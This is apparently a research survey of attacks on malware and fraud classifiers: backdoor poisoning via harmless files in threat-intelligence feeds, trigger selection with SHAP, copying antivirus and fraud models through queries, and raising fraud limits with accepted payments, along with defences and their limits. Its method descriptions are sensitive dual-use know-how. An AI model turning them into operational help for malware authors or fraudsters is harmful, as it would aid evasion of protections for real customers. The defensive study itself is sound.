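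The training set for each product contained 100,478 malware samples. At 66.53 queries each, that comes to about 6.7 million queries, roughly 1,700 times the 4,000 that Rigaki and Garcia used. At the reported average of 1.91 seconds per sample, the work takes a little over two days per product.

Collecting one verdict for each of the 200,000 or so training files would have taken far fewer queries. That was enough for Rigaki and Garcia's designs to reach about 94.5% agreement in the same tests. The other six and a half million queries added three points of agreement and, more importantly, located the decisive bytes.

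An attacker can run this attack on their own computer because most of the products set no strict limit on scans. With a cloud service, the attacker would have to send the vendor an average of 67 versions of each malware sample, nearly all identical except for the masked bytes.

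## Backdoors in malware classifiers through training samples, 2018 to 2026

A malware author can alter each file until it gets past a detector, or can try to plant a backdoor that lets through any malware carrying the trigger. Early attacks of this kind needed a lot of poisoned training data. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (Kozák and Jureček, 2025) summarises several. In 2018, Chen and colleagues reduced the accuracy of Android malware detectors by up to 30%. Sasaki and colleagues later made a logistic regression model miss over 80% of a chosen type of malware while it still caught other malware, but poisoned samples made up 15% of the training data, which would be 90,000 files in a training set of 600,000.

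### One file's route into the training set

*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that needed to poison only 1% or less of the training set. The attacker adds the trigger to a harmless program and submits it to a threat intelligence platform, where a pool of antivirus engines correctly labels it harmless. A security company acquires the file and its label, adds it to a smaller set of files vetted by its own staff, and retrains its classifier. The attacker then releases malware carrying the same trigger.

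The attacker submits harmless programs containing the trigger because the engines set the labels. If the trigger were in malware, the engines would label the file malicious and the classifier would learn to associate the trigger with malware. The engines label a harmless program benign, as the attacker wants, without any tampering. The attack on SpamBayes instead used genuine spam that contained innocent words.

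Companies rely on these feeds because they need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files. Harmless software is also extremely varied, including custom programs, old versions and files built with unusual compilers, so an unfamiliar harmless file doesn't look suspicious.

The labelling step can still keep a poisoned file out. In *Jigsaw Puzzle*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) labelled an Android app harmless if no engine on VirusTotal flagged it, labelled it malicious if at least four did, and discarded the rest. Under that rule, a single false alarm would exclude a poisoned app.

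### Choosing the trigger

A trigger is a set of features with a fixed value for each:

T = {(f_1, v_1), (f_2, v_2), …, (f_k, v_k)}

The attacker alters a program so that feature f_1 has the value v_1, and so on. To find features that strongly influence the classifier, Severi and colleagues used SHAP, a method of explaining predictions. SHAP divides the classifier's output for a file among the file's features:

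log-odds that the file is malicious = φ_0 + φ_1 + … + φ_M

Here φ_0 is a baseline and φ_j is the contribution of feature j. Positive contributions raise the estimated probability that the file is malicious, and negative ones lower it. Suppose the baseline is 0, a file's size contributes +2, its number of sections −0.5 and its timestamp −3. The total is −1.5, which corresponds to an 18% probability that the file is malicious. Adding up the absolute values of a feature's contributions over many files shows how much the classifier relies on it.

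The researchers then used two main methods to choose the values. One, independent selection, takes the most influential features and gives each either a rare value or a common value that indicates neither class. After three or four features, usually no genuine file has the same combination of values, so little in the training data contradicts the poisoned files.

The other method, called Combined, makes the trigger resemble harmless software. It picks the feature that most strongly indicates harmless software, then a common value of that feature that also indicates it. It repeats the process using only the files that have that value. Hundreds or thousands of genuine programs may already contain the resulting combination.

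### Results with 6,000 poisoned files

The main tests used the first version of the Ember dataset, which has 2,351 features per Windows program and 600,000 labelled training files, half of them malicious. A 1% poisoning rate means 6,000 files, equal to 2% of the harmless half. The attacks targeted a neural network and LightGBM, the type of tree ensemble released with Ember. At first the attacker could set any feature to any value found in the harmless training files. The success rates count only malware that the classifier caught before the attack.

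With 6,000 poisoned files and a trigger of 8 features, the tree ensemble missed about 97% of the malware carrying the trigger. With 1,500 files (0.25%), it missed 69% with the same trigger and 97.5% with a trigger of 16 features. Accuracy on ordinary files stayed at about 98.6% and the false positive rate rose by less than 0.1 percentage points, so an owner who tested the classifier only on ordinary files would not have noticed the backdoor.

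The neural network needed larger triggers. With the Combined method and 6,000 poisoned files, a 32-feature trigger succeeded about 95% of the time and a 128-feature trigger more than 99%. Poisoning more files did not always raise the success rate. For one kind of 16-feature trigger, going from 3,000 to 12,000 poisoned files cut the rate from 79% to 46%.

Few attackers could set features so freely in a working program. Ember computes 2,316 of its 2,351 features by hashing, which makes them very hard to control, and many of the other 35 depend on one another. Severi and colleagues built a tool that could set 17 of those 35. In the runs they used to test defences, again with 6,000 poisoned files, independently selected triggers limited to those 17 features got 41–44% of malware past the tree ensemble, compared with 17% for the Combined trigger. Restricted attacks with 12,000 poisoned files were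 about as effective as unrestricted ones with 6,000.

The researchers also attacked classifiers for two other file types, again using only changes that an attacker could make in practice. Poisoning 1.5% of the training data made a random forest miss 79% of malicious PDF files carrying the trigger. With 2% poisoned, a linear SVM missed 57% of Android malware carrying the trigger.

To check that the altered programs still worked, they tried to add the tree ensemble's trigger to 100 harmless and 100 malicious programs. They could add it to 75 of the harmless ones, and all 75 still looked harmless in a sandbox, an isolated environment for observing programs. Only 47 of the malicious programs still behaved maliciously, compared with 93 before. Most failures occurred because a program was already larger than the trigger allowed.

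### A trigger for one malware family

A malware author has little reason to protect other authors' malware. Yang and colleagues thought that a backdoor that any malware author could use would also be easier to find, and tested this with an existing detection method, MNTD. MNTD trains thousands of models, some with backdoors and some without, then trains another classifier to tell them apart. Against Severi and colleagues' attack on Ember, it scored 0.919 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

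Their alternative, Jigsaw Puzzle, looks for a trigger that works only in combination with characteristics that the author's own malware already shares. Let T be the author's malware, R all other malware, B harmless apps and m the trigger. The attack solves:

minimise over m: λ_1 · L(T + m, benign) + λ_2 · L(R + m, malicious) + λ_3 · L(B + m, benign) + λ_4 · |m|

L(T + m, benign) measures how far the classifier is from labeling the author's malware benign when that malware carries the trigger. The next two terms measure how far the classifier is from labeling other malware and harmless apps correctly when they carry the trigger. |m| is the number of features in the trigger, and λ_1 to λ_4 weight the four terms. The best trigger depends on the poisoned classifier, which itself depends on the trigger, the same two-level problem that arose with support vector machines. The algorithm therefore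 alternates between improving the trigger and improving a local copy of the classifier. The attacker submits only harmless apps carrying the finished trigger.

The experiments used 149,534 Android apps, of which 14,775 were malware from 400 families. About two thirds of the apps formed the training set, so the default poisoning rate of 0.1% was only about 100 apps. Across ten randomly chosen families, the backdoor let through between 74% and 98% of the protected malware. The same trigger worked on 9% to 66% of other malware:

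| Protected family | Success on that family | Success on other malware |
|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | 97.9% | 23.4% |
| Leadbolt | 92.7% | 8.7% |
| Tencentprotect | 95.4% | 50.0% |
| Cussul | 91.6% | 66.3% |
| Airpush | 74.2% | 12.3% |

Tencentprotect and Cussul closely resemble other Android malware, so it is hard to find a trigger that protects only them. Airpush samples have many malicious features, which a small trigger may not outweigh.

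MNTD failed to detect even the less selective backdoors, scoring between 0.52 and 0.55 for the three families tested in detail. It scored 0.960 against an ordinary backdoor on the same Android data. This comparison somewhat favours Jigsaw Puzzle, because the researchers gave MNTD information about which features the ordinary trigger was likely to use. The earlier test on Ember also used 4% poison, whereas Jigsaw Puzzle used 0.1–0.2%, so some of Jigsaw Puzzle's advantage over that attack may come from its lower poisoning rate.

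To make the attack more realistic, Yang and colleagues built triggers from pieces of code taken from harmless apps and accounted for the unwanted features each piece added. The attack's success rate was 92.5% for Mobisec, 79.1% for Leadbolt and 92.0% for Tencentprotect. They split the apps at random instead of by date, so these figures don't show how well the backdoor would work as malware changed.

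### Evasive files as poison

Malware altered to evade detectors can also end up in training data, whether or not its author intends to poison anything. Kozák and Jureček tested this without a trigger, using both altered malware and harmless programs altered to look malicious. They combined files from several automatic tools in a training set of 30,000. With 10% contamination, the classifier caught 83.9% of malware at a 1% false positive rate when the poison was harmless programs, and 86.1% when it was malware.

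That difference of about two points is weak evidence that harmless programs make better poison. In the experiments with one tool at a time, the training sets held at most 2,000 files, and the classifier caught only 62.4% of malware before poisoning. Afterwards it caught between 59.6% and 63.8%, so some of the poisoned classifiers caught more malware than the clean one.

Labels have a much larger effect. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, assumed that another detector labels the altered malware and incorrectly labels some of it as harmless. They trained 99 classifiers on each of two datasets, varying the share of altered malware that was mislabelled from 0 to 100% and the amount of altered malware from 0.1% to 20% of the training data.

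On the first dataset, 26.1% of altered malware evaded the original classifier. Adding altered malware equal to 0.5% of the training data, all labelled harmless, raised this to 92.8%. The classifier's F1 score on ordinary files, which combines how much malware it catches with how often its alarms are right, stayed at 0.996. But when at most 10% of the altered files were mislabelled, adding them generally made the classifier better at catching altered malware. On the second, more varied dataset, the classifier also improved when 20% of them were mislabelled.

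The 92.8% figure is a worst case. The first dataset was so uniform that the original classifier trained on it caught only 27.5% of the malware in the second. The same tools produced the altered files for both training and testing, so the classifier may have learned to recognise traces the tools leave. Košťál and Jureček simulated the labelling errors. Most leading antivirus products on VirusTotal resisted their altered files fairly well. If a feed's engines labelled most of the altered files correctly, this kind of poisoning would strengthen the classifier.

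### What the attacker has to know

An attacker planting a trigger needs to know which features the classifier uses, which Severi and colleagues assumed throughout and called a limitation. They did not always assume that the attacker knew the model. In one test, a trigger designed on their neural network reduced the tree ensemble's accuracy on triggered malware by about 82 percentage points, with 16 freely chosen features and 6,000 poisoned files. In another, giving the attacker only 20% of the training data changed the result by about 4 points.

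An attacker without access to the model could run SHAP on a surrogate and choose the trigger from the result. But Rigaki and Garcia found that even a copy that matches nearly all of its target's verdicts may rely on different features, and the trigger depends on those features. Severi and colleagues used surrogates that had the same features as their targets and were trained on public Ember data. The team also tried computing SHAP values by querying the target directly. This attack, restricted to the 17 features that their tool could set and using 1% poison, got about 55% of triggered malware past the tree ensemble, but it took a lot of computing time.

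The attack is much weaker when several limits apply at once. With a different type of model, 20% of the training data, the 17 features and a Combined trigger, accuracy on triggered malware fell by about 11% at a 1% poisoning rate and by about 40% at a 4% rate, or 24,000 files.

The Jigsaw Puzzle attack needed less data for some malware families than for others. With a tenth of the training set, the attacker protected 95% of Mobisec malware but only 49% of Tencentprotect. With a fifth, the figure for Tencentprotect rose to 91%. Designing the trigger with a much smaller neural network than the target's made little difference.

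None of these studies tested the full chain against a live vendor, from uploading a file to a shared feed to getting malware past the retrained product. Severi and colleagues came closest on the labelling step, which they tested with a sandbox and the ESET and Norton engines. Neither engine changed its verdict on a harmless program after the trigger was added. They then retrained their own classifiers, not a vendor's. Running the whole attack would mean poisoning a product that protects real customers. The mutated ransomware was uploaded to VirusTotal, but it has not been shown to harm a model.

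### Filtering suspicious samples

A company can look for poisoned files before it retrains. Severi and colleagues tried three filters, all limited to the 32 most important features. Isolation Forest looks for files that are easy to separate from the rest, HDBSCAN looks for dense clusters, and spectral signatures look for files that stand out along the main direction in which the data vary. The table shows how many of the 6,000 poisoned files each one caught in the attacks on the tree ensemble:

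| Filter | Rare trigger values | Common, neutral values | Combined trigger | Harmless files removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | 6,000 | 6,000 | 204 | 8,927–11,480 |
| HDBSCAN | 3,825 | 3,372 | 1,607 | 93,430–115,282 |
| Spectral signatures | 962 | 961 | 328 | about 45,000 |

Isolation Forest completely defeated the independently selected triggers with tolerable drawbacks, but only because the defender had guessed which features to examine. When it used all the features, it found about 1% of the poison. It also missed nearly all the files with a Combined trigger. The Combined attack's success rate rose from 17% to 21% after the spectral filter was applied.

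Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) found in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* that attackers could often achieve both strength and stealth, although the Combined trigger's low success rate in the runs above had suggested that they had to choose. They kept the trigger features fixed (17 for Ember 2018 and 19 for 64-bit Windows programs from the newer Ember 2024) and compared ways of choosing the values. The poison again made up 1% of the training data, or 1,200 of 120,000 files for the older dataset and 2,080 of 208,000 for the newer one.

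These are the results when the attacker put the trigger into harmless programs that resembled malware. "Caught" is the share of poisoned files that Isolation Forest found:

| Trigger values | Success, 2018 | Caught, 2018 | Success, 2024 | Caught, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare values | 97.9% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Combined | 86.9% | 0% | 72.3% | 2.6% |
| Neutral values that occur together | 79.3% | 1.1% | 98.9% | 10.3% |
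| High values within the normal range | 93.7% | 6.3% | 92.7% | 29.1% |

The choice of harmless programs mattered at least as much as the choice of values. When the attacker picked the programs at random, no trigger succeeded more than 17.4% of the time on the 2024 data. Harmless programs that resemble malware lie closer to the classifier's boundary, so using them probably makes the boundary easier to move.

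Utomo and colleagues changed lists of features rather than working programs, and attacked only LightGBM classifiers. They repeated each experiment three times, and some results varied widely, such as the 79.3% success rate, which had a standard deviation of 19 points. HDBSCAN was better than Isolation Forest at finding the last two kinds of trigger in the table, but it caught only between 26.5% and 43.7% of the poisoned files, leaving most of them in the training set.

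A newer filter looks for clean-label poison among the files labelled harmless, where any such poison must be. Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, group those files by important features, score the groups repeatedly and progressively isolate the suspicious ones. Their method needs no verified clean data and works with tree ensembles as well as neural networks. It reduced attack success by up to 90%, with poisoning rates as high as 5%, but it depends on identifying the features that the attacker is likely to use.

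### Limiting what each source can change

Another approach limits the damage each poisoned file can do if some get into the training data. Deep Partition Aggregation splits the training data into non-overlapping parts, trains a model on each, and classifies files by a vote of the models. Each poisoned file can affect only one model. If 250 models vote 150 to 100, an attacker has to change at least 25 votes to produce a tie, which requires at least one poisoned file in each of 25 parts.

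The guarantee is mathematically sound but limited. Severi and colleagues (2024) report that, with 250 models trained on a standard image dataset, the method could guarantee only half of the predictions against nine added or removed training examples. They rule it out for security products because it makes the classifier much less useful, and vendors can tolerate very few false positives. Nested training, a related defence that compares models trained on different subsets of the data to find suspicious files, also takes a lot of computing time and reduces performance.

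A vendor could apply the same principle to submitters by capping each one's share of the training set. With a cap of 0.01%, an attacker would need 100 accounts to place 6,000 files among Ember's 600,000, but only about ten to place Jigsaw Puzzle's 100 apps. Neither attack paper tested such a cap. It would fail against an attacker who can open enough accounts, and it would be hard to apply to files that reach the vendor second-hand without a record of who first submitted them.

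### Repairing a trained model

A company that suspects a backdoor may not be able to retrain the model from scratch, particularly if it bought the model. It can instead try to erase the backdoor by fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the model on a small set of clean files.

One such method, Selective Amnesia, trains the network on wrong labels until it can no longer do its task, then retrains it with clean data. Severi and colleagues (2024) tested it on a backdoored detector of malicious network traffic. Clean data equal to 1% of the training set didn't stop the attack. With 5%, the attack's success rate fell from about 65% to 30%, and even 10% didn't stop it completely. They also note that clean data is expensive because experts must check security data by hand.

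In *PBP*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024) try to find the part of the network responsible for the backdoor. Batch normalisation layers store the average and spread of the signals passing through them during training, including those from poisoned files. PBP trains a new network on clean files while making its signals match these stored values. It identifies the weights with the largest gradients in this process as the likely source of the backdoor. PBP then adds a little noise to the original network and fine-tunes it on clean files, reversing the updates to the suspect weights in alternate rounds.

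On Ember, ordinary fine-tuning left the success rate of Severi and colleagues' attack above 99%. PBP reduced it to 15–18%, still well above the "almost 0%" in the PBP paper's abstract. PBP did better against Jigsaw Puzzle on Android apps, reducing success to 1–13%. Some other fine-tuning methods removed that backdoor almost completely when 2% of the training data was poisoned, but failed at lower poisoning rates.

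Repairing the Ember network lowered its accuracy by about 2.5 points, which means roughly 5,000 more mistakes on the 200,000 test files. If many of those were false alarms, a vendor could not release the repaired model. Nguyen and colleagues normally set aside 10% of the training data for the repair, which for Ember is 60,000 files known to be clean, though they report that 1% can be enough. PBP also needs a neural network with batch normalisation layers, so it can't repair a tree ensemble such as the one released with Ember.

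## Probing and copying fraud detectors, 2018 to 2026

Outsiders have copied antivirus products using the products' verdicts, but there seems to be no public case of anyone copying a production fraud model. In studies of fraud detectors, researchers have mostly attacked models they trained themselves, often on the same few public datasets. The difficulty of copying a production model would depend largely on whether the attacker can see only what a buyer sees or what a merchant sees.

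### What the buyer and the merchant learn

A buyer whose payment fails usually gets a vague message. WeGive's *Stripe Decline Codes*, a help page for organisations that collect donations, advises showing donors a generic decline if Stripe suspects fraud or if the card is lost or stolen. A fraudster who sees that message can't tell which of these reasons caused the decline.

Some shops ask for extra verification instead of refusing a risky payment. Stripe lets merchants request 3D Secure, a check in which the card's bank asks the buyer to confirm the payment. Emburse's *Understanding The Stripe Fraud Challenge* describes another check, in which the cardholder gets a text message asking whether they attempted the payment. If they reply yes, they can try again without the same risk assessment blocking them; otherwise, if they reply no, they are advised to cancel the card. A fraudster learns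 from the request that the risk assessment stopped the payment, not a lack of funds, but the request also alerts the card's owner.

The merchant gets a much fuller record. The examples in Stripe's *Declines* show both the bank's own code and Radar's separate risk level when a bank refuses a payment. On plans that include scores, each payment also has a risk score from 0 to 99. By default, 65 or more means elevated risk and 75 or more means high risk.

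MaxMind sells fraud scores to merchants without processing their payments. According to MaxMind's *minFraud API Responses*, its scores run from 0.01 to 99 and are percentages, so a score of 20 means a 20% chance of fraud. Its most expensive service, Factors, adds reason codes, each with a multiplier that shows how much it raised or lowered the score. One sample response lists three multipliers:

- 45, for an anonymous internet address at which the service has also seen cards from many different issuers
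- 1.6, for the buyer's internet provider combined with the distance between the buyer and the billing address
- 0.34, for the past activity of the phone number

MaxMind doesn't say how the multipliers combine. If they simply multiply, the three together raise the score 24.5 times, and a final score of 12 would come from a starting score of about 0.5. Taking logarithms would then turn each response into a sum:

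ln(score) = ln(starting score) + ln(45) + ln(1.6) + ln(0.34)

This resembles the equations that Tramèr and colleagues solved to copy logistic regression models, except that here the provider supplies several of the terms. According to MaxMind's *Risk score reasons*, the service lists only multipliers above 1.5 or below 0.66, so some terms are missing. Five unlisted multipliers of 1.4 would together raise a score more than fivefold.

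### Card testing

Criminals already send payment systems huge numbers of automated queries. In card testing, they try stolen or guessed card numbers to find the ones that work, then use or resell them. Stripe's *Protect yourself from card testing* says criminals prefer to save a card to an account, because the bank's check usually doesn't appear on the cardholder's statement. Otherwise they make small payments that the cardholder may overlook. A shop under attack typically has a sudden rise in failed payments, often for small amounts and with nonsensical customer names.

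Card testing resembles model extraction, since both involve collecting many accept-or-decline answers. But a card tester wants to learn which cards work, so they repeat much the same payment with different card numbers. Many of the refusals come from banks, because the card has expired or its owner has cancelled it. Someone copying a fraud model would instead keep using a working card and vary the amount, the shop and the address to see when the answer changes.

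Stripe also keeps its card-testing controls separate from Radar's protection against fraudulent disputes, although both use the same risk factors. A card tester whom Stripe blocks may therefore learn nothing about the model that screens larger purchases.

Testers learn some useful things, such as which shops accept a small payment from a foreign card. They could in principle train a surrogate on their logs, but it would be trained mostly on tiny payments and dead cards.

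### Surrogates trained on other people's data

The published surrogate attacks assume that the attacker has data similar to the target's and so doesn't need to query it. Lunghi and colleagues describe work by Michele Carminati and colleagues, who in 2018 and 2020 attacked BankSealer, a fraud detection system for online banking. They assumed that the fraudster had infected the victim's device with malware and could read the victim's past payments. In one version, the fraudster trained a surrogate on transactions resembling the bank's, which could be old or come from another bank, and used it to design payments that BankSealer would not flag.

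In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*, Fursov, Morozov and colleagues (2021) attacked neural networks that read a customer's sequence of purchases. Their four datasets came from three large financial institutions and covered between 5,000 and 332,216 customers. Two models predicted the customer's age group, one predicted whether the customer would leave, and one predicted loan default, so none of the tasks was fraud detection.

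The researchers trained each target on 65% of the data and the attacker's surrogate on the other 35%. The surrogate learned from the true outcomes rather than the target's outputs, so this was not model extraction. The experiment shows what an attacker could do with a large sample of the same institution's records.

The most realistic attacks added purchases to the end of the customer's history, since nobody can change old ones. Concat FGSM starts with random purchases and uses the surrogate to replace them with ones that push the prediction away from its current class. The attacker then makes those purchases. The attack added six purchases in the loan task and four in the others. The table shows how often the attack changed the target's prediction. GRU, LSTM and CNN are types of neural network.

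| Task | Full access to a GRU target | GRU surrogate, GRU target | CNN surrogate, LSTM target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group, first dataset | 100% | 53% | 70% |
| Age group, second dataset | 95% | 81% | 20% |
| Customer leaving | 65% | 54% | 57% |
| Loan default | 86% | 56% | 36% |

These percentages count every changed prediction, including wrong ones that became right. That matters for the first age dataset, where the target model was correct only 56% of the time before the attack. According to the paper's text, altering about two purchases fools a model with a probability of at least 0.8, but when the attack used a surrogate model, this held for only one of the four tasks.

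The purchases could be cheap, since on the first age dataset one added purchase worked nearly as well with a spending limit of 300 as with a limit of 100,000. They were also easy to detect, because the method kept choosing the same few kinds of shop. A separate model trained to spot the altered histories was at least 99% accurate on test data in which half the histories were altered.

Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, used a public set of 284,807 European card payments from 2013, 492 of them fraudulent. With full access to a logistic regression model, they altered payments to reduce the share of frauds it caught from 92% to 56%. They reported that the altered payments also evaded a random forest trained on the same dataset.

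A fraudster probably couldn't make these payments. To protect customers, the dataset's publishers replaced 28 of the 30 features with mathematical combinations of the originals. In the example Fok and colleagues give, the attack changed every feature by 2.2. Although a buyer can easily spend 17.53 instead of 19.73, they can't change the 28 combined features by chosen amounts.

### Learning from accepted and declined payments

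Lunghi and colleagues think surrogates are extremely hard to use against card fraud detectors, mainly because fraudsters can rarely get labelled transactions. Their attack, FRAUD-RLA, starts with no transaction data and uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards.

In each round the fraudster has a new card. The program reads the features that it knows but can't change, and a small neural network proposes an average and a spread for each feature the fraudster controls. The program draws values from those ranges and submits the payment. The reward is 1 if the detector f accepts the payment and 0 if it blocks it, and the program adjusts the network to make accepted payments more likely. Its aim is to maximise the number of successful frauds over a limited number of attempts:

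total reward = Σ (1 − f(x_t)), summed over t = 1, …, t_max

Since every test is also a real fraud, the program has to balance trying something new against repeating what has worked. It learns which payments to make, but it can't predict how the detector would classify an arbitrary payment. Lowd and Meek's spammer likewise wanted to get messages through the filter rather than copy it.

The researchers tested FRAUD-RLA on payments from a simulator, on the European card data and on artificial clusters of points. The targets were random forests and neural networks, each paired with a rule that blocked any payment with a feature among the most extreme 10% of values. They compared FRAUD-RLA with mimicry, in which the fraudster copies the statistical pattern of genuine payments. Mimicry had an advantage because it was given a sample of genuine payments, which FRAUD-RLA doesn't need.

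The table gives the average success rate over the first 300 and the first 4,000 attempts. "History hidden" means that the fraudster neither knew nor controlled the features built from past payments on the card and at the terminal. The European data does not identify these features, so the researchers chose at random which features to hide or fix.

| Data and detector | Fraudster's position | First 300 | First 4,000 | Best mimicry |
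|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, random forest | Controls everything | 15% | 75% | 86% |
| Simulator, random forest | History hidden | 24% | 28% | 26% |
| Simulator, neural network | Controls everything | 72% | 89% | 90% |
| Simulator, neural network | History hidden | 80% | 97% | 33% |
| European cards, random forest | 50% hidden, 25% fixed | 46% | 64% | 34% |
| European cards, neural network | 50% hidden, 25% fixed | 88% | 96% | 26% |

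FRAUD-RLA beat the neural networks easily. But against the random forest on simulated payments, it learned almost nothing without access to the history. That is probably the most realistic case in the table, because the simulated features keep their meaning and many real fraud detectors use ensembles of trees. A fraudster with a 28% success rate would have had 2,880 of 4,000 payments refused.

Real fraud detection also differs from the experiments in ways that could help or hurt an attacker. Half the simulated payments were fraudulent, and the random forest's published results imply that it flagged about 4% of honest payments even before the extra rule. Few shops could accept that many false alarms, so a real detector would probably flag fewer payments and miss more fraud. The researchers also left out limits on how often someone can pay, as well as features that don't vary smoothly, such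 as categories, which could make a real attack harder. They say FRAUD-RLA is not ready to use against a real system.

### Obstacles at the checkout

Copying a model takes many more queries than getting a few payments approved. Tramèr and colleagues used an average of 827 hard labels to copy a simple logistic regression model. If those queries had been payments and half had been declined, the attacker would have had to explain more than 400 refusals or replace the cards, and pay for the other purchases. Fraudsters can make some of the payments with their own cards, but the refusals then build up under their own names.

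In *Combating Organized Platform Abuse*, He and Loh (2026), who work on fraud at the ride-hailing company Grab, argue that large criminal groups can spread the cost of fake accounts, scripts and devices, which get cheaper in bulk. Getting the money out doesn't get cheaper, because each bank card, merchant account or helper that receives it has to pass its own identity check. Fraudsters therefore send many payments to a few recipients.

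This limits how useful a copied payment model is. In one past case of promotion abuse, He and Loh started from a warning sign that was right about only 16% of the accounts it flagged. Counting how often the sign appeared among each recipient's customers raised that share to more than 91%. A fraudster with a perfect copy of the payment model could still get caught this way. The defender's advantage shrinks where criminals can cash out without identity checks, such as through some cryptocurrency services.

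The hidden payment history is harder to get around, because even an attacker with full access to a model needs control of the right fields. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) attacked neural networks while keeping every altered record valid. On a public dataset of online payments, restricting the attacker to fields they could plausibly change prevented most of the attack's successes. On loan applications, where borrowers report much of the data themselves, the restricted attack still produced an average of 2,832 valid records that changed the model's answer.

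An attacker copying a fraud detector also needs a large set of payments with believable histories to send it, which an outsider lacks. The shortage of labelled data that Lunghi and colleagues emphasise is less of an obstacle in model extraction, because the target supplies the labels. Fraud is so rare (0.17% of the European card payments) that a random sample would contain few payments that the target declines.

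The target model may also change before an attacker finishes copying it. After a surge in card testing, Stripe sped up the flow of data into Radar and launched upgraded models. Lunghi and colleagues write that an update can make a successful pattern useless, but they think a fast attack could finish before the model adapts.

### What changes with a merchant's access

Merchants avoid several of these obstacles. A shop whose Radar plan includes scores gets one for every payment, so its ordinary business gives it realistic, labeled payments at no extra cost. It can also tell a bank's refusal from a block by Radar. Someone who stole those records would have a training set, though it would cover only that shop's customers.

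Buying scores directly is cheap. MaxMind's *minFraud® service plans and pricing* lists prices of $0.005 per query for a score and $0.020 for a score with reasons, with no minimum commitment. At those prices, the 4,000 queries that Rigaki and Garcia sent to each antivirus product would cost $20 for scores alone or $80 with reasons, and the queries would not charge any payment cards. MaxMind suggests that customers use the reasons as extra inputs to their own machine-learning models. Using them as labels to train a copy could look the same from outside.

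A criminal would need an account or somebody else's credentials. Stripe warns that card testers who obtain a merchant's secret key can create payments with it. The key might also let them read the results the merchant receives, including scores. Stripe's test environment would not help, because its test cards return preset risk levels.

Hidden history remains a problem even when the service returns scores. According to MaxMind's *Risk scores*, the service combines more than 30 data points with other factors such as velocity checks, which look at how often something has happened recently. Some of the reasons it gives for a score reflect activity at other customers, which no single merchant can observe. Sending thousands of similar queries could also change the velocity counts and so the scores. Stripe deliberately alters the reported score of a small share of payments to measure how well its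 models work, so a copy trained on its scores would learn from a few false ones.

Reason codes might help an attacker identify these hidden effects, but the research on explanations is mixed. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier extraction attack that used rankings of the most influential features to decide what to vary next. The researchers replaced the ranking with a random choice and repeated the attack on 30 combinations of dataset and model type, with limits of 100 to 1,000 queries. On average, the rankings made no clear difference to how often the copy agreed with the original model.

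LIME, a method of explaining single predictions, also sorts numerical features into ranges and reports the edges. Using those edges to choose queries did raise agreement, by up to 41 percentage points. But by default LIME takes the edges from ordinary data, not from the model, and the researchers could usually get the same benefit by calculating edges from a small sample of their own. Withholding the explanations would therefore have done little to protect the model.

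None of the study's six datasets concerned fraud, and the attacker could set every feature and received full probabilities. The study didn't test numerical effects like MaxMind's multipliers, which contain more information than a ranking. The review *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites an attack in which explanations reduced the number of queries needed. The kind of explanation seems to matter a lot. Magara and colleagues note that explanations giving the model's exact slope for each feature are enough to reconstruct a linear model.

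Credit scoring is the closest comparison, since lenders often have to explain refusals. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) simulated an attacker who trained a surrogate on up to 2,000 credit decisions and their explanations. True explanations chosen to reveal as little as possible usually protected the model better than the alternatives.

A merchant, or someone with a merchant's credentials, therefore has a much better chance of copying a fraud model than a card thief does. The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Someone with this access could train a surrogate on scores from normal sales without sending unusual queries, and a provider that discovered the copy would have little reason to announce it.

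## Poisoning fraud detectors through accepted payments, 2018 to 2026

A fraudster may be able to change a fraud detector even if they can't copy it. If the detector accepts a fraudulent payment and nobody disputes it before the next retraining, the payment is labeled legitimate in the training data. The new model accepts similar payments, and the fraudster can try a larger one.

Most of the research on this loop comes from the Polytechnic University of Milan. Michele Carminati and colleagues there initially developed attacks that only evaded a trained model. They later simulated what happens when the bank retrains on the frauds that got through.

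### How accepted frauds raise the limit

Suppose a customer has made 20 payments, which average €50 with a standard deviation of €10. The bank blocks any payment more than three standard deviations above the average, so the limit is €80. A thief with access to the account makes five payments of exactly €80, and the customer doesn't notice. At the next update the bank calculates the limit from 25 payments:

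mean = (20 · 50 + 5 · 80) / 25 = 56

variance = (20 · (50² + 10²) + 5 · 80²) / 25 − 56² = 224

standard deviation = √224 ≈ 15

limit = 56 + 3 · 15 ≈ 101

The average rises by only €6. Most of the increase in the limit comes from the standard deviation, because the five payments make the customer's spending look more varied. If the thief now makes five payments of €100, the next limit is about €127.

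If the customer disputes the first five payments before the update, the limit stays at €80. If the dispute comes later, the bank can remove the payments and recalculate the limit, but the thief may already have used the higher one.

Checking the new model's accuracy may not reveal the problem. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that the evidence of poisoning is in the labels a bank would normally treat as the truth. A bank that tests its model on undisputed payments will count each accepted fraud as a correct decision.

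### A simulated attack on an Italian bank

In *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023) simulated this loop using real transfers from an Italian bank. They believe theirs is the first study of poisoning in fraud detection. The simulated fraudster has infected the victims' devices or stolen their login details, and can read their past transfers and send money from their accounts.

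The fraudster first studies when and how much each victim usually pays, then designs a transfer to match. Before sending it, they test it on the oracle, a stand-in for the bank's detector. If the oracle flags the transfer, the fraudster lowers the amount and tries again, giving up when the sum is too small to be worth stealing. Transfers that pass the oracle go to the bank. If the bank flags one, it freezes the account and the fraudster loses that victim. If the bank accepts it, the transfer enters the training data as legitimate, and after the next retraining the fraudster tries larger amounts.

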